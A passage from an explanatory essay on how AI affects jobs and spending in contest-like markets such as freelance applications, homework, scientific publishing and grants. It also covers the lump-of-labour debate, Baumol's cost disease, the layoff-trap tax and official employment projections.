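Philippon's measure covers the industry's income, not its employment. A constant unit cost means that revenue grows in line with the assets the industry handles. If revenue and average pay both grow by 50% and labour's share stays the same, the industry employs no more people than before. The finding therefore supports the claim that technology need not shrink a contest's revenue, but it does not show that technology protects jobs. The data also end before banks had language models, which can do some of the analysis that previously required people.

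### Job applications

A job opening usually goes to one person, and applicants compete for it partly by writing to the employer. Before AI, a letter tailored to the job took time to write, so it showed that the applicant was keen and probably competent. Freelancer.com, a large site where people bid for short jobs such as building a website, keeps records of every application, so economists could study what happened when AI made these letters quick to write.

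In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to measure how closely each application letter for a coding job fitted the advertisement. Before AI writing tools spread, a letter that was one standard deviation better gave a worker the same advantage as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favour better letters, since the workers who sent them had put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job. Once AI tools were common, employers gave much less weight to fit, and well-fitted letters no longer predicted who would finish the work.

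Galdin and Silbert estimated workers' abilities from data from before AI, then simulated the same market without letters to find out who loses. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. Average wages fell by 5% and the number of jobs filled by 1.5%. Workers were worse off overall, even though they no longer spent time writing letters. Employers were about as well off as with letters, because they hired less able people but paid them less.

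Able workers lose for two reasons. Employers can't easily recognise them without letters, since the other information on the site, including ratings, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tend to charge more, probably because they have better alternatives. Employers who can't tell applicants apart choose the cheaper ones, who are less able on average.

The simulation removes all the information in letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for over 114,000 jobs, or about 51 bids per job. They measured how many important words each letter shared with the job advertisement, and compared members with and without the tool.

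Letters written with the tool fitted the job advertisements 1.3 standard deviations better, and people who had written the most generic letters improved most. Employers noticed quickly, and the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply weakened by 52%, while the link with a job offer disappeared. Employers could not be sure who had used the tool, so letters written without it lost value too, by 36%, though they took as much work as before.

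Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which come from reviews of earlier jobs. The link between reputation and getting a reply became 22% stronger. This probably hurts newcomers, who have no reviews, but the evidence is indirect because reputation did not become more important for the final offer.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of people hired or in wages, unlike Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Cui and colleagues call this result preliminary. The members' tool wrote only about 17% of letters, and the data end five months after its launch, so the change was less complete in the real market than in the simulated one. The total could also stay the same while different people get the work, which accounts for most of the effect in the simulation.

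In the contest model, rivals who can compete with less effort use what they save to compete harder. On Freelancer.com, however, most people who used the AI cover-letter tool sent its letters with little or no editing. Employers began to ignore the letters, which partly ended the competition over them. Few applicants edited for longer, but those who did fared better. A one-standard-deviation increase in editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average chance, though people may take more care over jobs that suit them.

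When applicants can send as many letters as they like, they put their effort into sending more. Cui and colleagues cite a New York Times report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year. If the number of openings stays the same, the average application then has a 31% lower chance of success, and an applicant would have to send 45% more applications to expect as many successes as before.

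### Parents and AI tools for schoolwork

Parents face a similar choice when other people's children use AI for homework. Good marks are useful partly because they show what a child has learned and partly because they rank the child above others who want the same university place. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, tested which of these reasons matters more in decisions about AI.

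Parents of teenagers took part in four online experiments. In the main one, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI service, worth $60, for their child's education. They answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI.

One participant in 100 received a prize that depended on their answers. The researchers took the participant's answer for the case closest to the actual share of users and drew a random sum of money. A parent whose answer was higher than that sum got the subscription, and a parent whose answer was lower got the money. Under this rule, nobody can gain by exaggerating or understating what the subscription is worth to them.

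Parents offered $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI. Their offers were about $11, or more than 60%, higher when that share was 80% than when it was 20%.

All the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse on a mathematics test once they lost access. After reading this warning, these parents thought on average that AI harmed students' skills, while the other parents still thought it helped. The two groups offered almost exactly the same amount for the subscription. But the warning made parents more likely to prefer that no student used AI, with 57% preferring this, compared with 44% of those who had not read it.

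One would expect this if parents bought the tool mainly to help their children keep up. A parent who thinks AI is harmful may still buy it if other children have it, and would welcome a rule that stopped all children from using it. When asked why they let their own child use AI, parents who wanted a ban most often cited the fear of falling behind, though only about 20% did so.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran two further experiments to test another explanation, that parents take other families' use of the tool as a sign that it is good. Parents who heard that more teenagers used AI did not rate it measurably higher, nor were they measurably less keen on a ban. The larger experiment had 674 participants, so it could have missed a small effect.

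The main result has some weaknesses. Each parent saw all four cases together, which may have suggested that their answers should differ. Only about half of respondents passed a question on how the prize worked, and the rest could not continue. The warning reduced demand somewhat more in a second version of the experiment that left out the sentence about AI's benefits, so parents may ignore the risk mainly when they have just been reminded of those benefits.

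The experiments fit Frank's account of positional goods better than Tullock's contest model. In Tullock's model, a rival already competing as hard as everyone else has no reason to do more when the others increase their effort, and with more than two rivals will do slightly less. The parents in the experiments wanted the tool more as other families took it up. Such a market can grow quickly, because each new customer makes other people want the product more.

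Bursztyn and colleagues did not study jobs. If families pay for AI on top of what they already spend on education, the extra money goes mostly to AI companies and no one has to lose work. If they use AI instead of a private tutor, total spending on the competition may stay the same while a smaller share of it goes to workers.

### Scientific papers and grants

Researchers compete for university posts, grants, places in good journals and other researchers' time. Writing papers faster doesn't create more of any of these. But a good paper is also useful to its readers, so science isn't purely a contest, and more good papers could in principle justify more funding.

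Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers on three sites where people post work before peer review. They compared the words in each abstract with those a language model tends to use, and dated each author's adoption of AI to their first paper that looked AI-assisted. After that date, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). The estimated increase ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia.

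These numbers are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption from a researcher's first flagged paper can create a false rise in output. Suppose a researcher's output varies randomly around two papers a month, and a useless detector flags one paper in five. The month before the first flag will average only 1.6 papers, because busier months are more likely to contain a flagged paper. Months after the first flag average two again, so output seems to have risen by 25% even though the researcher's underlying average never changed.

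Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis using real papers but meaningless flags, such as whether the summary contained the word "data", "paper" or "find", and found much the same rise. In reply, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the problem in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* and used other methods that avoid it. The table converts the main estimates to percentages.

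| Method | Apparent rise in papers |
| --- | --- |
| Original study, arXiv | 36% |
| Replication of the original method | 43% |
| Same method, flags for ordinary words | 45% |
| Same method, random flags at different rates | 17% to 55% |
| Same method, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |
| Reply, adopters' output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% to 25% |
| Reply, adopters against later adopters and non-adopters | 7% |

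The last two rows are the most credible. The comparison of 2022 with 2024 has no control group, so it would include any general rise in output, but Kusumegi and colleagues found no rise when they applied the same method to the years before ChatGPT. The 7% is more likely to be too low than too high, because some authors in the comparison group later adopted AI. A gain of 7% to 25% is still sizeable, though AI may not account for all of it, since people with more papers to write have more reason to use AI. These estimates also reflect the models of 2023 and early 2024.

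The estimated differences between groups are also doubtful. The error that Renault and colleagues describe is larger for researchers whose papers the detector flags more often. If researchers who write in a second language use AI for more of their papers, their estimated gain will be overstated more than other researchers'. They may still plausibly gain the most, because writing in English was harder for them. By narrowing this gap, AI would make the contest closer, and rivals in Tullock's model spend the most when they are evenly matched.

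Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good writing has become a worse guide to good research, as it has in job applications. Among papers written without AI, those in more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, those in more complex language were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to review scores. That would undo some of the benefit of AI to researchers from less famous institutions.

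AI also helps people find things to read. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, people who came to arXiv from Bing opened books 26% more often than those who came from Google, and they read slightly newer and less cited work. Better search spreads readers' attention over more papers without giving them more time to read.

Submissions have since grown much faster than these estimates alone would suggest. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152.

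October has one more day than September, so the daily number rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The October increase therefore does not show that the cap failed, but one month is too short to tell whether the cap caused the slowdown. Like Amazon's limit on new books, the cap does little about growth that comes from many people each posting one more paper. Co-authors can also get around it by taking turns to submit.

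Funders have more power to limit effort because they decide which applications to consider. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, announced in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025) that it would accept at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

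A limit on applications per researcher can let AI reduce the total time spent competing for grants. Suppose 1,000 researchers compete for 100 grants, and each sends three applications that take 100 hours apiece. Together they spend 300,000 hours. If AI cuts the time per application to 20 hours and there is no limit, each researcher could send 15. They would then spend the same 300,000 hours and win the same 100 grants, while the funder would have five times as many applications to read. With a limit of six applications each, they would spend at most 120,000 hours.

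The time saved on applications can go into research. The number of scientists on the funder's grants need not change, because it depends on the size of the budget and how much of it is spent on salaries. People who help write applications are the most exposed, because a university can submit as many as a limit on applications allows with a smaller grants office.

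## Where the displaced workers and the money go

When a university needs fewer people to write grant applications, it keeps the money it used to pay the workers it no longer needs, and those workers still want jobs. The money and the workers may both move to other markets, so a forecast for the whole economy has to include the effects there.

### The lump-of-labour objection

Households that save money on tax returns can spend it in restaurants, which then hire, so the total amount of work can grow even if demand for tax returns is fixed. Forecasts of mass unemployment are often based on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that this total is fixed.

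a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* makes a forceful version of this objection. (a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the question.) The article's best example is travel agents. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, almost certainly because customers now book online. Yet the share of Americans in work is about the same as it was then, after adjusting for an older population. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies also rose from 87% of the general average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, though part of that rise could be because the worst-paid agents left first.

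The essay concedes in a footnote that demand for some things has a limit, since few households want a third car. This doesn't weaken its argument, which is about the whole economy. For the same reason, the argument doesn't imply that people in a particular occupation, such as travel agents, will be able to stay in it.

A stable employment rate also doesn't show what the people who left now earn. Trade with China is a useful comparison because it also brought cheaper goods and more jobs elsewhere. *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, which is optimistic about AI and jobs, cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that 6% to 33% of Americans lived in places where competition from Chinese imports lowered income per head, even after counting the benefit of lower prices.

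### Three routes for $100

How much new work appears elsewhere depends on who gets the money that automation saves. Suppose people used to earn $100 for a piece of work that AI can now do for $20 of computing. Suppose also that 60% of ordinary spending goes to wages, but only 20% of computing spending does, because most of it pays for chips, electricity and profit.

If competition cuts the price from $100 to $20, buyers have $80 left to spend on other things. In a contest, rivals may instead spend the whole saving on more computing to outdo each other. And if a platform controls access to customers, it may be able to keep the $80 as profit.

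| Route | Spent on computing | Spent on other goods | Kept as profit by the platform | Wages from this spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices fall | $20 | $80 | – | $52 |
| Rivals buy more computing | $100 | – | – | $20 |
| A platform keeps the saving | $20 | – | $80 | $4 |

The first route is the one in the lump-of-labour objection. It is the likely one for tax returns, though only about half of the lost wages reappear immediately. The second route is more likely in lawsuits and crowded attention markets, unless the extra effort also needs people.

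The table shows only the first step. The owners of the platform and the computing companies will spend some of their income and save the rest, and their savings can pay for someone else's new house or factory. Wages can also fall until employers are willing to hire everyone who wants a job. The number of jobs may therefore recover on any of the three routes, but workers may then have a smaller share of total income.

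### Baumol's cost disease

Displaced workers tend to move into work that is hard to automate. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, after studying the rising costs of the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

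Suppose 100 workers make either clothes or haircuts, each produces one unit a day, and people want equal numbers of both, so 50 work in each trade. If clothing workers become four times as productive and hairdressers do not, 30 clothing workers move to hairdressing. The remaining 20 make 80 units of clothing a day, and the 80 hairdressers give 80 haircuts. Everyone has 60% more of both, but a haircut now costs as much as four units of clothing instead of one, and hairdressing has grown from half of the economy to 80%.

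This result depends on people wanting more haircuts as they get richer. If they were happy to buy clothes instead of haircuts, workers could move the other way. Turner expects many of the freed workers to end up in zero-sum jobs, which would also fit Baumol's pattern.

Baumol's reasoning also assumes that the automated trade still employs people. Hairdressers' pay rises because clothing firms would otherwise hire them. If clothing firms need no workers, they no longer compete for hairdressers, and hairdressers' pay depends on how much customers want haircuts and how many displaced workers have learned to cut hair. Workers would still move into hairdressing, but because clothing firms no longer had jobs for them.

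### Imas's relational sector

Past automation left plenty of work that machines couldn't do. More capable AI might not, but people may still prefer some things to come from a person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending and jobs to shift towards the "relational sector", which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services that are worth more partly because a human was involved. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, art and handicrafts.

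Imas begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now putting more baristas in each shop. His main evidence is an estimate by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that over 75% of the historical shift of activity between farming, manufacturing and services came from people wanting different things as they got richer. Changes in relative prices, the mechanism in Baumol's account, explain only about a quarter.

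Rich households spend a larger share of their budgets on services that involve people than poor households do. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, Imas expects other households to shift their spending toward these services too.

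He claims only that this sector will remain large, not that workers will keep their present share of national income. Relational services employ nearly 50 million Americans, a little under a third of all workers. But that count includes people who do billing and scheduling, and customers rarely care whether a human does those jobs.

The economist Philip Trammell objected in a comment on the essay that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet spend almost nothing on human performers. As people got richer, they preferred to buy new products such as recorded music and films. AI could speed up the arrival of such products, so what the rich buy today may be a poor guide to what everyone will buy later.

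Imas argues that factories drove out craftsmen when most households could barely afford even factory goods, and that demand for human work can return once the machine-made version costs very little. Trammell's objection seems strong for entertainment, where recordings have replaced live performers for more than a century. It is weaker for care and teaching, which have grown a great deal over the same period.

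### Human time as a status good

Part of Imas's argument is about rank. In experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one, apparently because people felt a machine could always make another.

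Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, extend this reasoning to an imagined extreme in which every household owns a machine that produces any object, and nearly any service, for free. Designer trainers that now cost €870 would no longer impress anyone. But people would still care about status, and each person would still have only 24 hours a day. People would show off by having something that took up another person's time, such as a handmade table. They would therefore keep working for one another, and would still need wages and money to arrange it.

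Hirsch thought growth would disappoint people because it pushed them to compete for positional goods. Alfano and Maffettone see a benefit in this competition because not everyone's wish to rank above others can be satisfied, so the resulting demand for labour never runs out. They admit the argument is conjectural. It would fail if the machine could also copy human beings, and they do not examine how the distribution of wealth would change on the way to such a world.

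It is less clear that buyers will pay enough to support many jobs. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human, but they may not do so, and the figure doesn't show how much more they would pay.

Buyers also have to know who made the work. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which over 11,000 people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-generated. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, at least a third chose a favourite that they believed was human-made but was AI-generated.

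An illustrator can earn a premium for human work only if buyers trust the label that says a person made it. Alfano and Maffettone mention shirtmakers who offer embroidered initials on factory-made shirts so that they look handmade, and sellers of AI pictures have the same temptation to pass them off as human work. Nurses and baristas don't have this problem, because patients and customers can see who is serving them.

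### A few rich buyers or many ordinary ones

The number of these jobs also depends on who gets the money. For example, AI might displace 200 workers in an economy of 1,000 households with one worker each. If the savings reach everyone through lower prices, each household needs to buy about eight extra hours a week of other people's time to employ all 200. If the savings go to ten households that own the platforms, each must employ 20 people full time.

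Ten very rich households might be able to afford this, but they would also have to want it. Each additional helper is less useful than the last, and enjoying a personal chef, a trainer and a private concert takes time. a16z expects the very rich to create new service industries because they have to spend their money somewhere, but they could also spend it on land, which employs nobody, or save it.

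Status is scarce. A personal chef impresses the neighbours only while most of them don't have one, and a famous chef has to be better known than other chefs. These jobs resemble the superstar markets described earlier, in which many people compete for a few good positions.

Displacement also makes paying for other people's time a weaker status symbol. If millions of people lose office jobs and offer personal services instead, those services become cheap and confer less status. A society can employ a great many people this way without many of them living well. Victorian middle-class families, for example, could keep servants because servants earned so little.

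Imas thinks his argument works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on exporting standardised goods could lose that income to automation before their own citizens are rich enough to pay each other for services valued for human company.

### Layoffs and consumer spending

Workers who lose their pay also buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms may automate too much, even if they all see this danger, because a firm keeps the whole saving when it replaces a worker, but its rivals bear most of the loss in sales.

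Suppose a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does, so automating it saves $70. Suppose also that workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and that those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay from new work or benefits. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that automated the task loses only $5 and the other six together lose $30.

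Suppose the extra cost of automating a task with AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates until this cost reaches $70 − $5 = $65, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If all seven firms could make a binding agreement, they would subtract the full $35 instead of $5 and stop at 35%.

| Averages per original task | No automation | Firms agree on a limit | Seven firms compete |
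| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 |
| Gain in profit | – | $6.13 | $1.63 |

Competition leaves both workers and owners worse off than the agreement would. More rivals make this worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the sales lost to its own automation. With very many firms, the automated share reaches 70%, twice the share that would be best for them as a group. Firms can end up with less profit than before AI. If AI cost $70 a task and were effortless to install, each firm would save $30 per task and lose only $5 in sales from its own decision, so it would automate everything. Once all seven had done so, each would have lost $35 in sales per task, $5 more than it saved.

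Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals. If ℓ is the total loss in sales per task and N is the number of firms, the tax is

ℓ × (1 − 1/N),

or $30 in the example. The firm then stops at 35% of its own accord, and the government can spend the revenue on retraining. A universal basic income would support living standards and sales, but in this model it would not change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits would not change the decision either, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

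The layoff trap is a different problem from fixed demand in one market. In the layoff trap, sales fall because customers have lost their income, and this can happen even to products that people would gladly buy more of. Where demand is fixed, as it is for tax returns, workers can lose their jobs even if customers are as rich as before. An economy can have many markets with fixed demand and no general shortage of spending, as long as the money saved gets spent elsewhere.

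The trap also matters very little within a single market with a fixed prize or audience. Paralegals spend almost none of their pay on lawsuits. If they spend 1% of it, an automated task costs the legal industry 70 cents in sales instead of $35, and the tax almost disappears. When paralegals lose their jobs, the lost sales are at shops, landlords and restaurants. The model therefore fits layoffs across much of the economy better than layoffs in one profession.

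Even then, borrowing may replace the lost spending. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 40 cents. The original $100 in wages leads to $90 of further spending. After automation, that figure is $66 if prices fall, $50 if rivals buy computing, and $42 if a platform keeps the saving. But the money that owners save can be lent, and interest rates normally fall until someone borrows and spends it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would remove the case for their tax. They think the case holds when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through a bad period.

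Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, include interest rates and investment in a model of the whole economy. They also find that automation can cause a slump, though they do not predict one, because it moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting rates, but it must accept higher inflation at first, and rates may later reach zero. They favour subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to hire without making AI more expensive.

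Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign to look for is falling profits in industries that are laying off many people, since cheaper production should raise profits. They say layoffs are not yet large enough for this to show.

In a contest, a tax on computing has a different justification, closer to Frank's argument for taxing positional spending. The four firms in the earlier example compete for a $100 million prize and together spend $45 million on computing and $30 million on staff. If a tax doubles the price of computing and the firms still divide their budgets the same way, they get half as much computing for their $45 million, the government collects $22.5 million, and each firm wins as often as before. The tax brings back jobs only if firms respond to the higher price by using people instead of computing.

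## Forecasting job losses in these markets

A government deciding whether to tax computing needs an estimate of how many jobs AI would remove without the tax. Forecasters often begin with an occupation's *exposure*, or how much of its work AI could do or help with. Exposure is useful for choosing which occupations to watch, but it can't show whether employment in them will rise or fall.

### What exposure measures leave out

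The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort American occupations into four groups by combining five earlier measures. Three of these are based on what AI could do in principle, such as whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. According to TechInformed, the most exposed group contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

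The Bureau warns that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline". The ranking is relative, so it would stay the same if AI became twice as good at everything. The measures of what AI could do are based on the technology of mid-2023 or earlier. All five measures treat a job as a bundle of independent tasks, although one task that AI can't do may delay all the others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that exposure measures usually ignore the costs, laws and social factors that determine how quickly firms adopt the technology.

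Even a perfect measure of exposure would leave out demand. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to prepare a tax return and to keep a small firm's books, so the two jobs are equally exposed. If households file as many returns as before, half the preparers lose their jobs. If the demand elasticity for bookkeeping is 2 and prices fall with costs, the number of bookkeepers doubles.

Exposure also doesn't measure how much work people still do after AI produces a first draft. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates execution, such as writing code or drafting a report, from evaluation, or judging whether the result is correct. In Gan's illustration, a 10% fall in human execution work reduces total labour by 7.5% in an occupation where execution makes up 60% of tasks, and by 5.7% where it makes up 40%. These figures assume constant output, and Gan notes that actual employment also depends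 on how much output grows.

White-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012 that Gan examined, with no break in the trend after 2022. A forecaster who looked only at the years since ChatGPT could easily mistake this older trend for an effect of AI.

### Combining three estimates

A better forecast starts from the identity in the first section, in which employment equals the labour share times the revenue pool, divided by the wage. The forecaster chooses a market, a group of workers and a date, then estimates how much each term will change by then.

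A forecast of the pool can start from the kind of market. If demand is satiated, the pool falls with the price. In a contest for a fixed prize, it stays about the same if all sides get the same tools and nothing limits their effort. In an attention market, it depends on what audiences and advertisers spend. Company accounts are a good guide to labour's share and payroll records to the wage, and the calculation doesn't use the volume of output.

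Take a hypothetical market in which the pool grows by 5%, labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, and the average wage rises by 2%. Employment then changes by a factor of

1.05 × (40 / 60) / 1.02 = 0.686,

a fall of about 31%. A market with 1,000 workers would have 686 left, even though revenue and pay had both risen. The table changes one estimate at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Change to the hypothetical case | Employment |
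| --- | --- |
| None | down 31% |
| Pool shrinks by 10% | down 41% |
| Pool grows by 20% | down 22% |
| Labour share falls to 30% | down 49% |
| Labour share falls only to 55% | down 6% |
| Wage falls by 10% | down 22% |
| Wage rises by 10% | down 36% |

The result is most sensitive to labour's share. Each one-percentage-point fall in that share eliminates about 1.7% of the original jobs, while each one-point reduction in the pool's growth eliminates about 0.7%. With labour's share at 40%, the pool would have to grow by 53% to keep everyone employed.

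A 20-point fall in labour's share is also much larger than any in the advertising agencies' accounts, where the share fell by about one point or less in a year. A forecaster who expects such a fall within a few years needs evidence that AI will soon take over far more of the work than it has at the agencies.

Forecasters can easily count the same saving twice. Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $60 goes to workers, and AI replaces half of their work at a cost of $5. If the price stays at $100, labour's share falls to 30%. If competition cuts the price to $75, the pool of spending shrinks by a quarter, but labour's share falls only to 40%. Workers receive $30 either way, so at the same wage half of them lose their jobs. A forecaster who combines the smaller pool with the 30% share would predict job losses of 62.5% instead of 50%.

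The average wage can also rise just because lower-paid workers leave. Five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $100,000 earn $75,000 on average. If three juniors leave, the average rises to about $86,000, although nobody has had a raise. This could matter in practice because AI seems to affect junior hiring most.

### A simulated labour market

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The simulation begins with 300 people and 25 firms, each with eight positions. In the main version, an AI worker costs 70% of the human wage and applies to five firms in every period, while people find openings more slowly. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and dismiss a person when an AI would save enough money. They add positions when they expect the extra output to cover its cost.

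| Demand elasticity | Rise in unemployment | Fewer people employed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 7.2 points | 21.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 points | 0.8 |

AI fills about a third of the jobs in every row. At an elasticity of 4, firms add enough positions for the AI and nearly all the people. At 1.5 they don't, although Bessen's formula would predict jobs to increase at that elasticity. The results differ because Bessen assumes that machines make each worker more productive, while Fofanah assumes that AI takes a whole position.

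A less expected result of the simulation is that more expensive AI raises unemployment more. If an AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but they also expand less, and unemployment rises by 9.2 points because AI fills so many of the openings. This result depends on firms treating AI as another applicant. A real firm might not consider AI if using it saved no money.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism works and which assumptions it depends on, but not how large the effect is in a real economy, and Fofanah doesn't claim otherwise. The 95% confidence interval for the first row, 6.3 to 8.0 points, covers only the variation between 30 random runs, not uncertainty about the assumptions. The simulation assumes fixed wages, for example, so people can't keep their jobs by accepting less pay.

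The simulation is also a poor guide to markets where attention or rank is fixed. It covers only elasticities above 1, which excludes both satiated demand and a fixed revenue pool. In the simulation, a firm that expands takes no sales from other firms, whereas a new video usually takes viewers from other videos.

### Choosing work with room for demand to grow

Benjamin Todd applies the idea of elastic demand to career choice in *How not to lose your job to AI*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He recommends skills that are hard for AI, help to deploy it, produce things people could use far more of, or take others a long time to learn. This advice fits the identity quite well, because work that AI can't do protects labour's share, growing demand enlarges the pool, and scarce skills raise the wage.

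Todd illustrates the point about demand by contrasting tax returns with taxis. People file tax returns once a year whatever the price, but when Uber made taxis cheaper and more convenient, people used them much more, and some spent more on them than before.

This advice is good but easy to misapply. Todd's own examples of things people might want more of include better entertainment, luxury goods and research. People may want better films without having more hours to watch them, and luxuries appeal partly because others can't have them. Research often depends on a fixed grant budget. A more useful test is whether total spending would rise if the work became cheaper.

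Todd also suggests building a close relationship with an audience. That could work very well for those who succeed, but not everyone can, because audiences can follow only so many people. Todd makes a similar point about human-made art, noting that "not everyone can be an artist".

### Official forecasts and employment so far

In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of American jobs will grow by 3.5%, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The table compares the Bureau's last two rounds of projections with recent employment.

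| Occupation | Projection, 2024–34 | Projection, 2025–35 | Employment so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | up 4% | down 0.3% | up 3.6% from 2024 to 2025 |
| Journalists | down 4% | down 5.9% | payroll jobs down 39% from 1999 to 2025 |
| Graphic designers | up 2% | down 1.7% | – |
| Lawyers | up 4% | about average for all legal occupations | legal services up 1.7% in the year to April 2026 |
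| All occupations | up 3% | up 3.5% | up 10.9% from 2015 to 2025 |

The Bureau has lowered its job projections for writers, journalists and designers, but it still expects only small changes. This is partly because it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, for instance by waiting for convincing evidence of a long-term change. It advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of its projections rather than the exact numbers.

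O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends 27-3043.05* reproduces the earlier projection that the number of writers would grow from 135,400 in 2024 to 140,300 in 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* now puts the number in 2025 at 140,300, so the occupation reached its projected 2034 level nine years early, while AI writing tools were spreading. The Bureau expects almost no further change because it thinks AI will dampen demand.

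This is some evidence against a rapid collapse, but it isn't strong. About 65% of writers are self-employed, and a self-employed writer whose income halves still counts as employed. Revisions to the Bureau's estimates could also account for some of the rise.

**Journalists.** BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026) cites official figures showing that payroll jobs in journalism fell from 64,590 in 1999 to 39,250 in 2025, or about 1.9% a year. The new projection, reproduced in WageDex's *Editor Job Outlook* (2026), implies a loss of only about 0.6% a year, but it includes the self-employed, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. In the previous round of projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* attributed the decline to falling advertising revenue and mergers between news organisations and didn't mention AI. A forecast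 for journalists therefore depends heavily on the revenue pool.

Employers are more pessimistic about graphic design jobs than the Bureau is. According to Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?*, a World Economic Forum survey of over 1,000 employers ranked graphic designer as the 11th fastest-declining job up to 2030. The same survey ranked software interface designer among the fastest-growing jobs, so some of the decline may come from designers changing job titles.

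British officials are far more optimistic about creative work in general. Skills England's *Sector Skills Needs Assessment* projects 27% growth in 30 priority creative occupations between 2025 and 2035, while WageDex calculates from the Bureau's figures that American jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media will grow by 1.5%. The two forecasts cover different occupations, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so at least one is likely to be badly wrong.

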